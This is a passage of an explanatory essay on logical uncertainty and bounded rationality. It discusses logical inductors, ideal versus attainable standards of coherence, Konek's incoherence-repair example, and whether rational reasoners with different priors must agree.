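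If the factor were a million instead of nine, Q(B) would converge to about 99.9999%. Two reasoners could therefore accept the same axioms, see the same proofs and both satisfy the logical induction criterion, yet still end up at 50% and 99.9999% on whether arithmetic is consistent. This disagreement acts like a difference in priors, and no proof in PA can remove it.

Someone who could trade in both markets would profit from such a gap. If a sentence costs 40 cents in one market and 70 cents in the other, buying a share in the first and selling one in the second makes 30 cents whether the sentence is true or false. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule this out, because it applies to each market separately. A stricter criterion that also covered traders who deal in both markets would force the two prices of every sentence together. But each market's prices would then depend on the other's,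 so the two reasoners would have to compute their prices jointly, much as if they were running a single inductor.

No published theorem appears to bound how quickly two logical inductors approach each other on provable sentences, or to show that exchanging prices would speed this up. The protocol in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* accepts any predictor, so it could start from an inductor's prices. Over a long series of sentences, each settled by the end of its day, two such systems would come to agree within ε on most of them. But this agreement would come from the calibration procedure built around the inductors, and it would not extend to undecided sentences such as B.

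## Whether the standard must be attainable

Aaronson's method for imitating ideal Bayesians takes more computation than anyone could carry out, and no program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether a standard that nobody can meet still applies to us. If it does, tractability only limits how close a system can come to being rational; otherwise, a theory has to be tractable to count as a theory of rationality.

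### Standards for limited reasoners

People who hold that "ought" implies "can" conclude that we have no duty to be coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with Christopher Cherniak's example of someone who wants to check 140 beliefs for consistency. An extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through all 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²) combinations of true and false. (The article calls these "pairs of beliefs", but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) That is the time needed to try every combination, and solvers like the one Finger and De Bona tested are often much faster. But if the beliefs are about arithmetic, no program can check their consistency in every case, however fast it runs.

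Cherniak's alternative, "minimal rationality", requires a reasoner to draw some useful inferences and remove some of its inconsistencies. People can meet this standard, but so can very bad systems. For example, the proof-search program that answers 1/2 to everything it can't settle draws some sound inferences.

Herbert Simon wanted economists to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with someone with the information and computing power that people actually have. His best-known proposal is satisficing. Someone selling a house can't compare every offer that might arrive, so they set a price that is good enough and accept the first offer that reaches it. Similarly, a reasoner can search for proofs only until an estimate is good enough for the decision at hand.

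Good went further and defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking. In Savage's bet on a digit of pi, a type II reasoner buys the ticket without computing the digit if the computation costs too much. But deciding whether to compute also takes thought. If a computation worth 45 cents cost 44, working this out might cost more than the one cent gained. We could subtract the cost of that thought too, but then we would have to think about whether to do so, and so on. In practice a reasoner has to stop somewhere and follow a rule it hasn't shown to be optimal.

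In 1983 Good tried another way to make coherence attainable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it. A coherent reasoner can't give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 1/10, but can give that probability to "the accomplice has a 7 in mind". *Bounded Rationality* objects that this changes the subject from the digit to the accomplice. Good's method also works only as long as the reasoner doesn't connect the two, because a coherent reasoner who is certain that the accomplice knows the digit has to give both statements the same probability, either 0 or 1.

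### The ideal as a measure

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr argues that unattainable standards do apply to us. She compares them to library rules. Kerry ought to return her books by 6:00, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true because they rank the possible outcomes by the same rules and differ only in what they treat as fixed. Similarly, we can say that a reasoner ought to know a particular digit of pi and that, given that it hasn't done the calculation, it ought to assign probability 1/10 to each possible value.

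Carr adds that only the ideal standard is free of arbitrary choices. We excuse people for limited memory and slow calculation but not for wishful thinking, although all three are common and people can improve on them. She finds no sharp line between the limits that excuse us and those that don't. The designer of a computer system has to draw the line by choosing a time limit, and a system that is excellent under a one-second limit may be poor under a one-hour limit.

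But the ideal gives little guidance to reasoners who fall short of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, which we use to evaluate performance, from a prescription for improving it. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition, but nobody would teach them to a child who makes mistakes in sums. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that we also have to confirm that central results about idealized reasoners hold in other settings. Demski's troll shows why. A logically omniscient reasoner can safely conditionalize on theorems because it learns nothing from them, but a computable reasoner that does so can be led to almost any degree of belief.

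### When a partial repair does harm

For an ideal to be a useful measure, being closer to it should be better. Some goods don't work this way. *Settling the Unsettled*, which discusses Julia Staffel's book on degrees of rationality, *Unsettled Thoughts*, gives the example of a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing. Staffel argues that rationality is different, because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better.

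Konek tests this claim in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* with an example that shows that the direction of the repair matters. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He correctly gives heads a probability of 20%, but he also gives tails 20%. His probabilities add up to 40%, so a bettor can buy two tickets from him for 40 cents in total, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, and be sure to collect $1. The table compares his beliefs with several repairs. The penalty is the sum of the Brier scores for heads and tails, averaged using the coin's true chances.

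| Heads | Tails | Guaranteed loss per dollar of tickets | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30 cents | 0.68 |
| 50% | 20% | 15 cents | 0.77 |
| 35% | 35% | 15 cents | 0.545 |
| 20% | 50% | 15 cents | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.32 |

Raising Joshua's confidence in heads to 50% halves his incoherence but makes his beliefs less accurate, because it replaces the one figure he had right. Two other changes reduce his incoherence by the same amount and make his beliefs more accurate.

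This case doesn't refute Staffel's claim, because she doesn't say that every reduction in incoherence is an improvement. As Konek explains, she argues that there is always some way of moving toward coherence that makes a reasoner more accurate, whatever turns out to be true. For Joshua, one such way is to move straight to the nearest coherent beliefs, 50% and 50%. At 35% each, his penalty is 0.545 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

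But even this path can lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua must choose between a bet that pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, and one that loses $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails. If he gives heads a 20% chance, he values the first at $3.80 and the second at $4.60, and correctly takes the second. If he gives heads a 50% chance, he values them at $3.50 and $2.50 and takes the first, which costs him 80 cents on average. Konek concludes that we should measure the practical value of beliefs by the decisions they lead to, rather than by how much a bettor could win with a Dutch book. He argues that some path toward coherence is still guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided we measure the two in sufficiently similar ways.

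Joshua knows the coin's chances, so he can move straight to 20% and 80%, which is better than following any guaranteed path. A system that gives 10% to "the digit is a 7" and 10% to "the digit is not a 7" is in the same position. A Dutch book shows that something is wrong with a set of probabilities, but not which one to change. The nearest coherent figures here are 50% and 50%, but someone who knows how digits behave would keep the first at 10% and raise the second to 90%.

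In arithmetic, we can't reliably measure how far a system's probabilities are from coherence. For a finite list of sentences, the coherent probabilities are weighted averages of the assignments of true and false that Peano arithmetic (PA) doesn't refute. As a program finds more refutations, fewer assignments remain, so its estimate of the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities can rise but never fall. The program can therefore show that a system is at least a certain distance from coherence, but in general it can't show that the system is no further away.

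Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, raises a different difficulty. Comparing someone with an ideal reasoner requires an ideal reasoner with the same evidence, and sometimes there can't be one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about 80% of participants judged "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Someone who learns that they made this mistake should trust their own calculations less and rely more on experts. But no ideal reasoner can have this person's evidence, because an ideal reasoner can't know that it has broken the laws of probability.

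We could use the ideal only for requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as coherence. Daoust objects that this restriction leaves out most of what Bayesians require. The restriction works better for logical uncertainty, where coherence is the main requirement in dispute. But a system that knows 1% of its past proofs contained errors should use that fact when it judges its next proof, and it can't learn how from a comparison with a logically omniscient reasoner.

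### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Mercier and colleagues don't think it is enough for a limit-computable prior to approach an ideal forever, though this might satisfy someone who accepts an unattainable ideal. They argue that at any finite stage, we don't know whether the current guess is close to the final probability, or even whether it is too high or too low.

One objection is that scientists constantly rely on statistical results that hold exactly only for infinitely large samples. Mercier and colleagues reply that we also know how fast the error in these results shrinks, and that sensible scientists rely on them only when it shrinks fast enough. For 1,000 coin tosses, for example, a standard inequality guarantees at most a 1.4% chance that the frequency of heads differs from the true probability by more than five percentage points.

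A coherent prior over PA can't come with a similar guarantee. If one program produced successive guesses at the probabilities and another calculated how long to wait for any desired precision, together they would compute the prior, which is impossible. More research therefore can't find a computable rate of convergence.

But statisticians also use methods with no general guarantee of how fast they improve. Nearest-neighbor classification labels a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that versions of it approach the lowest possible error rate whatever process produces the data. In 1982 Luc Devroye proved that for any classification method and any number of past cases, there is a process on which the method's error rate is still poor. People use such methods anyway because they can set aside some cases with known answers and see how often the method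 gets them right.

This suggests a more favorable view of logical inductors. The complaint applies to their limiting prices, which are coherent and so can't have a computable rate of convergence. But an inductor also produces prices each day, and theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues describe how these prices behave before proofs are found. The limit-computable prior built by completing arithmetic has no such guarantee, and its early guesses needn't reflect any pattern in the truths already proved.

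We can also test an inductor's daily prices by recording them and comparing them with later proofs. This is weaker than testing a classifier, because the test cases aren't a random sample. The sentences that someone settles by next year tend to be the easier ones, and a system that does well on them may do badly on the harder ones we care about. No proof in PA can test the prices of sentences that PA leaves undecided. Bruno de Finetti suggested restricting probability to matters that a finite procedure can verify, which would exclude these sentences, but the system would then no longer cover every statement.

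### Whether reasoners have to agree

It is also doubtful that rational people must agree, even if they could. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. In 1987 Aumann defended this assumption with a principle he credited to John Harsanyi, that people can reasonably assign different probabilities if they have different information, but not if they have always had the same information. The economist Faruk Gul objected that nobody has ever had a prior but no information, so it is unclear how the assumption applies to real people.

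In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that people who go on disagreeing usually presume that they reason better than their opponents, and that they would condemn this presumption in anyone else. They think most such disagreements involve self-deception.

Hanson gives a more formal argument in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He asks people to consider how they came to have their priors. A "pre-prior" is a probability function that covers both facts about the world and facts about who received which prior. A person is "pre-rational" if their prior equals their pre-prior conditional on the priors everyone actually received.

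Suppose a coin toss before birth gave Alice a prior of 70% for some claim and Bob 40%, and the opposite result would have swapped their priors. Alice accepts that the coin had nothing to do with the claim, so her pre-prior for the claim must be the same whichever way the coin landed. It can't equal both 70% and 40%, so her prior is pre-rational after at most one of the two results. If she and Bob also have the same pre-prior and are both pre-rational, they must have the same prior.

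Alice can avoid this conclusion by denying that their priors had similar origins. She may think, for example, that her upbringing was a better guide to the truth than Bob's. Their disagreement is then about history, and evidence might settle it. She can also refuse to reason from a pre-prior she never held, much as Gul refuses to reason from a prior. If her prior fails the test, Hanson's condition doesn't specify which pre-prior she should use to correct it.

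The argument is especially relevant to the two logical inductors that gave "PA is consistent" limiting prices of 50% and 90%. Their designers may have to admit that the difference comes from an arbitrary choice unrelated to arithmetic. If so, neither can defend keeping their figure by claiming that their own system had better access to the truth. But the argument doesn't show whether they should settle on 50%, 90% or something else.

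Others deny that a body of evidence supports only one opinion. Carr imagines two people who study quokkas, small Australian marsupials. One needs to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, to become 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while the other needs only 19. Simple priors can produce these figures. Suppose each person gives this generalization some initial probability and, if it is false, considers every proportion of black noses equally likely. After n sightings, all of black noses, the odds that it is true have grown by a factor of n + 1. Someone who starts at 1/7, or odds of 1 to 6, reaches 4 to 1, or 80%, after 23 sightings, while someone who starts at 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5, gets there after 19. It is hard to see what would make 1/6 rational and 1/7 irrational.

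Roger White objects that this makes rational opinion arbitrary. If the evidence permits either of two conclusions, we might as well take a pill that picks one at random. The usual reply is that people don't regard the permitted opinions as equally good, because they judge them by the opinion they already hold. After 19 sightings, one person is at 80% and the other at 77%. By the Brier score, the first expects a penalty of 0.160 for staying at 80% and 0.161 for moving to 77%. Each person therefore has a reason to keep their own opinion, though here it is very small. White can answer that the other person has the same kind of reason.

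More evidence makes the difference between the quokka watchers even smaller. After 1,000 sightings, both are more than 99% confident, but the two inductors' disagreement is permanent.

People may also have practical reasons to share standards, even if rationality permits several. Drawing on work by Sinan Dogramaci, Sophie Horowitz, Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden, Carr argues that we can rely on other people's conclusions only if they respond to evidence as we would. A community with shared standards can divide the work of gathering evidence, so it benefits from choosing one set, even if the choice is a convention, like driving on the right. Thomas Kuhn and Philip Kitcher argued that science does better when scientists have different standards and pursue different theories. Carr replies that our conventions may not be the best ones, and that scientists may produce better arguments if each is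 convinced that the others ought to agree.

But people can sometimes learn from each other's conclusions without sharing a prior, as long as they know how their priors differ. When the more cautious quokka watcher reports 77%, or odds of 10 to 3, the other can correct for the difference by multiplying the odds by 6/5. This gives 4 to 1, or 80%, which is what they would have concluded if they had seen the quokkas themselves. The correction is easy for two people and one question, but for many people and millions of questions, a shared prior saves a lot of bookkeeping. That is a good reason for users of the same system to want one, but it doesn't show that someone with a different prior is irrational.
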